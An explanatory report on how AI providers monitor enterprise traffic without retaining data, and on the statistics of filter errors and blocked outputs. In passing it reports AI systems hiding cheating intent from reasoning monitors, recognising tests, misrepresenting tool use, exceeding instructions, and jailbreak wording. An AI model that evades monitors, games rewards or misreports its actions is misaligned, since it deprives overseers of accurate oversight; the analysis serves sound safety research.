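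Suppose our bank had built its customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model. Under ZDR, the prompts and answers stay on computers that the bank controls. OpenAI's automated system analyses them there or reads them from there (the preview doesn't specify which), and it can link a question asked on Monday to another asked on Thursday. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the bank holds.

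If the system finds a risk, the bank receives the full alert and its own staff investigate. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, for example "cyber" and "high", and uses these to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation behind the alert. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can send the relevant text as part of an appeal.

A program has to read a message in some form to judge whether it is dangerous, so the bank has to let OpenAI's system decrypt the content, at least for a moment. The promise depends on OpenAI's staff having no access to the content while it is decrypted. The Next Web pointed out that no outsider could check this claim until OpenAI published the technical white paper it had promised for September.

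Convective gives September 22 as the start of the rollout. It is unclear whether the white paper has been published. Until it is, customers have a clear description of what OpenAI's staff are supposed to see, but much less information about what would stop them from seeing more.

### Anthropic's answer

The day after OpenAI's preview, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required data in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026) relays that report in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* and makes the fair point that where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether there has to be one. Anthropic's plan would leave a copy with the customer, whereas ZDR had meant that no copy existed.

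Anthropic announced the plan, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, together with Claude Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Until the plan was available, eligible customers got zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For those months, the customers Anthropic trusted most were exempt from the storage it had called essential.

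Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the system opened as a public beta on November 23. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it covers Anthropic's own platform, that platform's AWS version, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

If the bank's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.2, the bank can now store the prompts and outputs in its own Amazon or Google storage and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. Automated monitoring scans a rolling window of the bank's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen credentials. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond its instructions and breaks into an internal database.

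When the monitor finds something, it creates a *Safety Case*, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team therefore has to look up the conversation in its own storage and then report back to Anthropic. On Bedrock, and where Google runs the models, the cloud company operates the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations.

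OpenAI and Anthropic thus started from opposite positions and ended up close together, differing only in details. Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the keys, and whether to turn off review by Anthropic's staff. A company using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could therefore still allow Anthropic to read flagged conversations.

It is also unclear how long customers must keep the data. The Stack reports that they can apply their own retention policies. The monitor needs the data for its whole window, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the window's length. Help Net Security notes that this makes it hard to work out what an attacker could hide by spreading requests over time.

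AWS will offer temporary zero data retention on Bedrock until December 31, 2026, and will then store all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days. A bank that wants to avoid this has a few weeks to set up its own storage.

### What a provider can't learn from a category

Suppose OpenAI receives an alert from the bank marked "cyber, high". The bank's security testers might have asked the model to probe the bank's network, with permission. A criminal might have stolen an employee's login. The model might have started looking for passwords when asked to tidy a database. Or the classifier might have misread ordinary code. The category and severity could be the same in all four cases, and only someone who reads the conversation can tell them apart.

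The bank can do that, and it knows things that OpenAI doesn't, such as whether it hired any testers that week. The customer is probably the better judge of many alerts. The arrangement works less well when the person responsible is on the bank's security team, or when the whole company is a front. Both providers limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which should exclude most fronts but doesn't protect against a dishonest employee.

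The loss is greater when Anthropic tries to fix the model. Suppose the monitor raises 100 alerts across many customers in a month, and the customers report that 80 were false alarms. Anthropic would then know that four in five alerts were wrong, but not what those 80 conversations had in common, which it needs to know to repair the monitor. It also couldn't look at the other 20 to see whether the model had declined or had written something harmful that a filter then blocked. A customer could send examples, but it would take on work and risk its own confidentiality for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

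Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement in August as one over how much original content a company needs besides the alert. He explains in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Gogia considers OpenAI's design workable because security companies have relied on indirect signals for a generation, but he doesn't regard it as a forensic record and notes that OpenAI never claimed it was one.

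He also argues that zero retention moves the work of investigating from the provider to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for its system, but customers pay their cloud company for storing the data and for each time the monitor reads it. They also need people to answer the alerts. A large bank has a security team on duty all night, but a small clinic that qualified for the same arrangement might not open a serious alert until Monday.

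If attackers target several companies at once using logins stolen from each, each company will hold only part of the evidence. Pogorelec cites a September Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to look for patterns across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether its monitor can match one customer's traffic against another's.

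When customers store their own records, a thief who breaks into the provider no longer finds everybody's conversations in one place, but the copies are spread across many more places, some of them less secure. If a customer caused an accident, it may also hold the only copy of the draft and have the most to lose from it. If the provider kept a hash of each record, it could detect tampering but could not recover a record that the customer had deleted.

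### Reading by staff and customers

Under the ordinary 30-day rule, no Anthropic employee can read a stored conversation by default. Access usually starts when an automated system flags a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can then open it, and each time they do, the system records the access in a log they can't change or suppress. Some customers can also get a record of who has looked at their data.

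These controls work well against employees who might read conversations out of curiosity. They protect less against poor judgement, because the log shows that a reviewer opened a conversation but not whether the reviewer understood it. They also steer reviewers towards flagged material. It is unclear whether a researcher could read a random sample of unflagged answers to find out what the filter had missed, because Anthropic gives a flag as one example of how review can start and doesn't list the others.

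The model's developer may have no access to these records. When a business uses Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, AWS holds the 30 days of traffic, its staff may review the flagged part, and it shares none of it with Anthropic. If Fable 5 repeatedly drafted bad code there and a filter stopped it, Anthropic, which could retrain the model, would not see the drafts. When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer that doesn't answer, so it's worth having someone check that mailbox.

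On consumer services, the provider still holds the conversations under both new systems. OpenAI writes in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it is developing features to keep conversations private even from its employees, with exceptions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life or plans to harm others, might go to a human reviewer.

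Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the bank's storage under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards includes drafts that a filter blocked. If it does, the bank's security staff may be able to read attack code that the filter had just withheld from one of their colleagues; otherwise, they have to judge an alert without seeing what the model wrote. For a bank, letting its own cleared staff read the draft is probably the smaller risk, but that would be harder to defend if the draft concerned a biological weapon.

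### Outside auditors

In November, OpenAI let several outside organisations work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, working in a secure environment under rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

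People in that position could in principle check the most important claims about suppressed outputs. They could compare a blocked draft with the filter's verdict, or see whether the company deletes what it promises to delete. But checking a monitoring system doesn't necessarily involve reading customers' conversations, and OpenAI has no text from zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers to show an auditor. An auditor would have to ask the banks whether their alerts were accurate.

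A bank's own auditors and regulators are in a better position under the new designs than under the old form of ZDR, because there is now a copy for them to inspect and the bank already has procedures for giving them access. However, they would see only the part of the problem that involves that bank, and nobody outside the provider has an obvious way to see it across all customers.

### Voluntary disclosure to the police

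A company may also contact the police without waiting for a court order. OpenAI reportedly flagged and banned an account before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the case is now cited in arguments about when a company should contact the police.

Banning an account and calling the police require different levels of confidence. A company can ban someone for breaking its rules, and if the ban is a mistake, that person loses access to a chatbot. A mistaken police report could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel. But if the company doesn't report a real plan, it may miss a chance to prevent deaths. Someone has to read the conversation, often more than one message, to distinguish a real plan from fiction.

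They would mainly read what the user wrote. A person's threats, plans and mentions of weapons are in the prompts, and they would be just as alarming if the model had refused every request. A blocked draft could add something if, for instance, the model had begun to help with a plan before the filter cut it off, but it would reveal more about the model than about the danger the person posed. Such cases are therefore a reason to keep flagged user messages for a while, but only a weak reason to keep blocked drafts.

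Under the new enterprise designs, a provider would have little information to volunteer. If an employee at the bank typed a threat into the bank's assistant, OpenAI would receive at most a category and a severity, which would hardly be enough to take to the police. The bank would have the messages, and whoever on its security team opened the alert would decide whether to report the threat.

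## What blocked outputs show about a model

If a reviewer finds that the blocked attack code from the opening example works, they know that GPT-5.6 Sol can write working attack code in response to that conversation. The blocked output doesn't show how often the model does this or why it did so this time.

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one attempt and an exploit on the next. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) compare studying such untypical but important outputs to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft. One crash proves that an aircraft can crash, but working out the crash rate also requires knowing how many flights landed safely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for researchers who search for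 failures on purpose, since finding a failure doesn't give its probability.

### Four explanations for one draft

A blocked draft may reflect what the model can do, what it tends to do, how the user prompted it, or a mistake by the filter.

A reviewer can often spot the filter's mistakes by reading the draft together with the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example from testing, where an automated check rather than a filter judged the answers. On difficult prompts involving hate, GPT-5.5 avoided an unsafe answer 86.8% of the time, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that already contained disallowed material. Its policies permit such translations, but someone who read only the answers could have concluded that the new model was more hateful.

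A harmful draft can also look harmless when the prompt is missing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical ingredients as "food flavorings". A reviewer who saw such a draft without the prompt might mistake it for a recipe.

If the draft is harmful, the next step is to check whether other models could have written it. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result because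 the controls had led it to suspend both models for everyone, but anyone with the prompts could repeat the comparison. Fable 5's outputs had reached Amazon's researchers and so were not blocked, but the same check works on a blocked draft.

To learn how likely the model is to write the exploit, the company can run the same prompt many times. A model that writes it on half of its attempts is very different from one that does so once in 10,000. If the model never writes the exploit in n independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean attempts, for example, the model might still write the exploit 1% of the time.

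The company can then vary the prompt to see how much the user contributed. If the model writes the exploit when asked directly, most users could get it. If it does so only after forty messages of elaborate role play, few people will see it by accident, but an attacker may be willing to go to that effort.

### What the blocked pile contains

A filter can make two kinds of error, so describing its accuracy takes at least two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that the filter blocks. *Specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it lets through. *Precision*, the share of blocked outputs that are harmful, depends on both the filter and how common harmful outputs are.

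Suppose a model writes 10 million outputs, of which 0.02% are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,999 | 9,993,001 | 9,998,000 |
| Total | 6,799 | 9,993,201 | 10,000,000 |

The filter's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99.95%, so it wrongly blocks only one harmless output in 2,000. Its precision is about 26%, since 1,800 of the 6,799 blocked outputs are harmful. Most blocked outputs are harmless because the model produces far more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

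A lawyer or journalist who obtained these 6,799 outputs and called them all dangerous would therefore be wrong about most of them. Companies sometimes accept low precision on purpose. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

### Working back from the block rate

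A company that knows its filter's error rates can estimate how many outputs are harmful from the block rate alone. The method is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 and widely used in epidemiology, where researchers have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an output can end up in the pile:

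block rate = sensitivity × harmful share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harmful share)

The first term counts correct blocks and the second counts mistakes. Solving for the harmful share gives

harmful share = (block rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the filter blocks 6,799 of 10 million outputs, or 0.06799%. So

(0.0006799 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.0001799 / 0.8995 = 0.0002

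which is the correct answer, 0.02%.

Now suppose the company believes that its filter wrongly blocks 0.06% of harmless outputs instead of 0.05%. The block rate hasn't changed, but the estimate becomes

(0.0006799 + 0.9994 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.9994 − 1) = 0.0000799 / 0.8994 ≈ 0.00009

or about 0.009%, less than half the true figure. If the company assumed 0.07%, the estimate would be negative. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points either way, it would need to check about 190,000 harmless outputs.

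The correction changes the estimate much less when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the packages, and the correction raised that figure only to 26.5%, even though the classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound packages in a test set. With the same error rates, a filter in our example would block about 580,000 harmless outputs along with 1,650 harmful ones.

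The estimate also becomes unreliable when the filter is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which approaches zero as the filter approaches guesswork and so magnifies any error in the numerator. The paper also notes that a company can reuse error rates measured on one model's outputs for another model only if the filter makes the same mistakes on both.

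A company that kept the drafts can avoid much of this difficulty by reading some of them. If reviewers read a random 400 of the 6,799, they would find about 106 harmful ones. Allowing for chance, they could then estimate that the full set contains roughly 1,500 to 2,100 harmful outputs, which is far more useful than an estimate that could be negative. This is a strong reason to keep the text, or at least a random sample of it, instead of only counting blocks. The company would still need the filter's sensitivity to work out how many harmful outputs got through.

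### What the filter missed

Reviewers cannot determine a filter's sensitivity from its blocked outputs alone. Suppose the filter in the example catches only 45% of harmful outputs and the model writes 4,000 of them instead of 2,000. The filter still blocks 1,800 harmful outputs, along with 4,998 harmless ones, so it blocks only one fewer output in total than before. But 2,200 harmful outputs reach users instead of 200.

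Statisticians call it the *selective labels problem* when a decision determines which cases anyone gets to check afterwards. A court that refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Similarly, reviewers of an AI filter see the outputs it blocked but may never look at the ones it let through.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) found an extreme case in AI agents that handle transactions for customers. A language model checked the agents' conversations and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defects. In one part of the study it reported no defects, so the Rogan–Gladen correction had no detections to adjust. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a checker provides almost no information about the true rate.

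Test sets can also give a misleading estimate of a monitor's sensitivity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested a monitor designed to detect misbehaviour by the company's own coding agents. The monitor gave a high enough severity score in 97.6% of checks on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as serious. The set is small, and if OpenAI had used the monitor to find those transcripts, the figure would be too high.

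OpenAI also tested the monitor on kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, by removing each category from the instructions and rerunning the monitor on examples of that category. Fewer than half of the serious cases still reached the level that human reviewers mainly look at, although 95% reached at least the next level down. A store built only from the top levels would therefore probably be weakest on new kinds of failure.

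A random sample of delivered outputs fills part of the gap. If reviewers read 20,000 of them, they should find about four harmful ones when the filter catches 45% of harmful outputs, and probably none when it catches 90%. That is enough to tell a bad filter from a good one, but too few to measure a good filter's performance, because only about one in 50,000 of the outputs it delivers is harmful.

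Reviewers can find more problem outputs by sampling more heavily where they are likely to occur. Pinterest, the image-sharing service, does this to find posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample that favours widely viewed posts and those with a high risk score, but gives every post some chance of selection. Pinterest then weights the sampled posts to correct for their unequal chances of selection when it estimates how common violations are.

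Suppose 100,000 of the outputs our filter delivered scored just below the threshold, including 150 of the 200 harmful outputs it missed. Reviewers could read one in ten of that group and one in 1,000 of the rest, about 20,000 in all. They should find about 15 harmful outputs near the threshold, each of which counts as ten in the estimate of all missed harmful outputs. But they would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the other 50, which the filter scored as safe, and finding just one would add 1,000 to the estimate.

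Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which takes about a fifteenth of the time that human review alone would, but false positives become a problem again. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is a mistake, so they treat a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the posts behind it. A labeller with the same error rate would raise about 50 false alarms on our delivered outputs for every harmful output the filter had missed.

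### Error rates of deployed filters

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples generated from written rules about what a model may and may not discuss. An early version was very hard to get past but would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The same methods gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74% with a different set of rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

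The chemical-weapons filters cut the success rate of a set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This figure resembles sensitivity, but it covers only attacks that the researchers thought of. Real users' harmful requests might be easier or harder to catch.

The successor systems interfere less with ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs on real traffic and against paid attackers:

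| Design | Share of real queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One filter that reads both together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger filter | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| A first check on the model's internal activity, then a combined filter | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last column counts techniques that got answers to most of the attackers' target questions. It can't serve as a false-negative rate, because an attacker may fail hundreds of times before finding a technique that works repeatedly.

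The figures in the middle column partly reflect the researchers' choice of thresholds. For the first two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in advance so that each design would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Someone who later saw a low block rate on Claude might attribute it to the model's good behaviour, even though the low rate came largely from those thresholds.

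The paper reports on a *shadow deployment* of the final design from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the filter flagged outputs in real traffic but did not suppress them. According to the paper, the filter would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the same figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries".

A user who wants to know how often Claude will wrongly refuse can ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal to someone estimating how common harmful outputs are. If the filter flags 0.05% of all queries and also 0.05% of harmless ones, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a harmful share of zero. If the false-positive rate is instead 0.03% and the filter catches 90% of harmful queries, the harmful share is about 0.02%. Choosing between these estimates requires reading what the filter flagged.

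Block rates for Claude Fable 5 are much higher. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, so fewer than 5% had at least one switch. This figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of queries because a session contains many requests. If each session had 20 requests and blocks fell on them at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

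The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests by Vals AI, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. This suggests that the safeguards stopped the model on roughly two in five of the questions. A false-positive rate measured on everyday conversations would therefore be badly wrong for a biology department.

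In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches fell by about 85%. Anthropic described the update as a change to the safeguards, which it had deliberately made very broad at launch. A researcher who saw only the monthly count of blocked biology outputs could not tell whether the safeguards had changed or the model had become much safer.

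Making a classifier more sensitive can increase false positives. The classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users who work on cybersecurity to expect frequent switches. It also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, but doesn't publish the rates.

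### Rare misbehaviour in real traffic

OpenAI has tried to measure the model's own behaviour without relying on what a filter blocked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method behind the harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's replies to past conversations. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on its real answers to check how accurate their forecasts were.

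They also tried forecasting from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, which are close to what a store of blocked outputs would contain. The comparison covered 13 cases, across several releases in the GPT-5 series, in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from random conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases. Forecasts from the difficult prompts did so in 7, about the number expected by chance.

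GPT-5.5's results are probably the best evidence that a collection of past failures is a poor guide to how often a model fails. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about harassment, it answered unsafely 17.8% of the time. On ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy before any filter acted. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, but the two don't conflict, because the difficult prompts show where the model is weak and the random sample of traffic shows how often users run into that weakness.

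The forecasts from random conversations also had large errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2. Across all 20 categories, their forecasts were not reliably better than assuming no change from the previous model.

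OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the most dangerous outputs may be rarer than that. The sample also excludes business customers and anyone who opts out of this use of their data, as someone planning an attack has good reason to do.

The grader can also catch a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than another's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved just as often. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, so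 some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

### The user's part in a blocked output

One could object that blocked outputs are mostly evidence about users. Suppose 1% of requests to one model concern software attacks and the model writes harmful code in response to 2% of them, so 0.02% of its responses contain harmful code. A second model behaves the same way but is popular with hackers, so 3% of its requests concern attacks and 0.06% of its responses contain harmful code. If both models receive the same number of requests, the second model's store of blocked code will grow three times as fast.

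The objection is correct that a company shouldn't rank two models by how many outputs its filter blocked, even if both use the same filter. But in this example both models have the same weakness, and the hackers only exposed it more often. A user can't get working attack code out of a model that can't write it or always refuses.

A company can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its users' prompts by giving both models the same prompts. To test how much the mix of prompts matters in OpenAI's forecasts, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's users and from its own users, then compared the rates of misbehaviour. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the live service caused the biggest forecast errors, including most of the error on the calculator trick. The change in users' prompts therefore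 had a moderate effect for these two successive versions of ChatGPT, but the effect could be much larger for a model that attracts a new kind of customer.

A comparison between two models is unfair if the prompts were chosen because one of the models failed on them, even if both models get the same prompts. Suppose two versions of a model each have a 10% chance of writing a harmful draft in response to any prompt in a difficult set. The company collects 1,000 prompts on which the old version did so and tries them on the new version, which writes about 100 harmful drafts. The new version looks 90% safer, but the old version would also write about 100 if the company ran it on those prompts again.

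Prompts written to defeat a particular model have a similar bias. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than Astra on one set of attacks partly because the attacks targeted earlier models.

OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same unfinished tasks from its own coding agents, drawn from a mix of work by GPT-5.4 and an earlier version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, though nearly all the extra cases were minor. Sometimes it started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models received the same messages, so the users could not have caused the difference.

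## Using blocked outputs to test models, repair filters and detect drift

Blocked outputs show where a model has failed, so a company can test its next model for the same failures. They are a poor guide to how often a model fails. The company can also use them to correct the filter and, together with a sample of ordinary traffic, to work out why its block rate has changed.

### Building tests from past failures

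*Red-teaming* means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Testers usually have to invent their prompts, but a store of blocked outputs supplies real ones.

In the earlier example, 1,800 of the 6,799 blocked outputs were harmful. Reviewers first set aside the false positives, which will be useful for repairing the filter, and then sort the harmful outputs by what went wrong. One group might contain working attack code, and another medical advice that contradicts a leaflet in the prompt.

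Software can do a rough first sort. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this kind of work (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, a program groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title for each group. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio is designed to find patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, which may be what testers most need. Somebody still has to read the drafts that don't fit any group.

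The testers then remove personal details but keep whatever caused the failure. In the warfarin question, they can delete the father's name but must keep the name of the drug. They may have to leave some conversations out altogether, since data protection law can limit reuse for a purpose the user never agreed to.

The new model answers each prompt several times, and people or an automated grader mark the results. The model receives only the prompt and any earlier messages, but the graders can also use the old draft as an example of a bad answer. The company then calculates a failure rate for each group. If the new model writes attack code in response to 3% of the relevant prompts and contradicts the leaflet on 20%, the developers know that contradicting the leaflet is the more persistent problem.

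The closest published equivalent is Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. OpenAI introduced them because its older tests had become saturated, meaning models passed nearly everything and the scores no longer distinguished better models from worse ones.

The harder tests can also become outdated. Williams and colleagues list the models' scores on them next to the rates in live traffic. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 gave none, but the rate in live traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns. On extremism, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score, while the live rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The 0.8 figure must be based on very few cases, but a test that every model passes can't detect an increase of any size.

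Old tests lose their value partly because developers work on the failures they can measure. After they fix those, most of the remaining failures are ones the tests don't cover. A collection of past failures also leaves out those the filter missed and any new kind of failure. For example, the calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no prompt from an older model's failures would have been chosen to test for it.

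Models can also often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a mixture of transcripts and asked it which ones came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Models are less likely to recognise prompts from live use as tests, as OpenAI points out about its own prompts, so testers should keep as much of the original wording as privacy allows.

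*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases, which catches old failures that return, and a fresh set, which reflects new uses. Blocked cases that new models reliably pass belong in the permanent set. They no longer help much in comparing models, but a sudden failure on one of them would be worth investigating.

### Repairing the filter

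To repair a filter, people label a sample of the outputs it blocked and a sample of those it delivered, preferably without seeing the filter's scores. Suppose that in the earlier sample of 400 blocked outputs, 200 of the 294 harmless ones and 10 of the 106 harmful ones scored just above the threshold.

If the company raised the threshold past those scores, all 210 would get through. Each output in the sample represents about 17 in the store, so the company would stop blocking about 3,400 harmless answers but would deliver about 170 more harmful ones. The filter already missed 200, so the number of harmful answers reaching users would almost double. That might be reasonable if the harmful answers were mild insults, but it would be terrible if they were about nerve agents.

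The company also needs the delivered sample, because the harmful answers that a stricter filter would catch are among those that users received.

When harmless and harmful outputs get the same scores, no threshold can separate them, so the company has to retrain the filter on labelled examples of both.

Anthropic used Clio in 2024 to look for such mistakes in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each group of similar conversations, they compared the average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed pointed to likely errors.

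The classifiers often flagged requests for help with job applications, possibly because CVs contain many personal details and Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group asking for unrestricted role play on sensitive themes.

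These results cover flagged conversations, so they don't show how many answers Anthropic wrongly blocked. A missed conversation may also have been harmless because the model refused. Since the study treated Claude's rating as the truth, it would not have found any mistake that Claude and the classifiers both made. For a filter that blocks answers, people would need to check at least some of the ratings.

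Labels also depend on the company's rules. Anthropic counted the explicit translations as violations, but OpenAI permits some translations of text that already contains disallowed material. Reviewers at the two companies could therefore label similar drafts differently, and a filter trained on one company's labels might make mistakes at the other.

Clio normally hides private details from the people who use it by leaving them out of the summaries, discarding groups that come from only a few accounts, and checking the group descriptions again at the end. For safety work, Anthropic turned off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff could trace results back to individual accounts. With newer systems, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the provider may have to rely on business customers for labelled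 examples.

### Training the model on the filter's verdicts

A company with 1,800 harmful drafts may also want to train the model to stop writing them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The company could lower a draft's score whenever the filter flags it. The model might then write fewer harmful drafts, or it might write harmful drafts that the filter doesn't recognise, since these also avoid the penalty.

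In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) compares this to the immune system destroying tumour cells it can recognise and leaving behind those it can't. A filter that only blocks answers doesn't have this effect by itself, because it doesn't change the model.

Hochberg describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which one model monitored another during reinforcement learning. Training penalised the second model whenever the monitor caught it cheating, for example by getting the reward without doing the intended task. After prolonged training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the intent. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse. Losing readable reasoning would be serious, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) finds that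 monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

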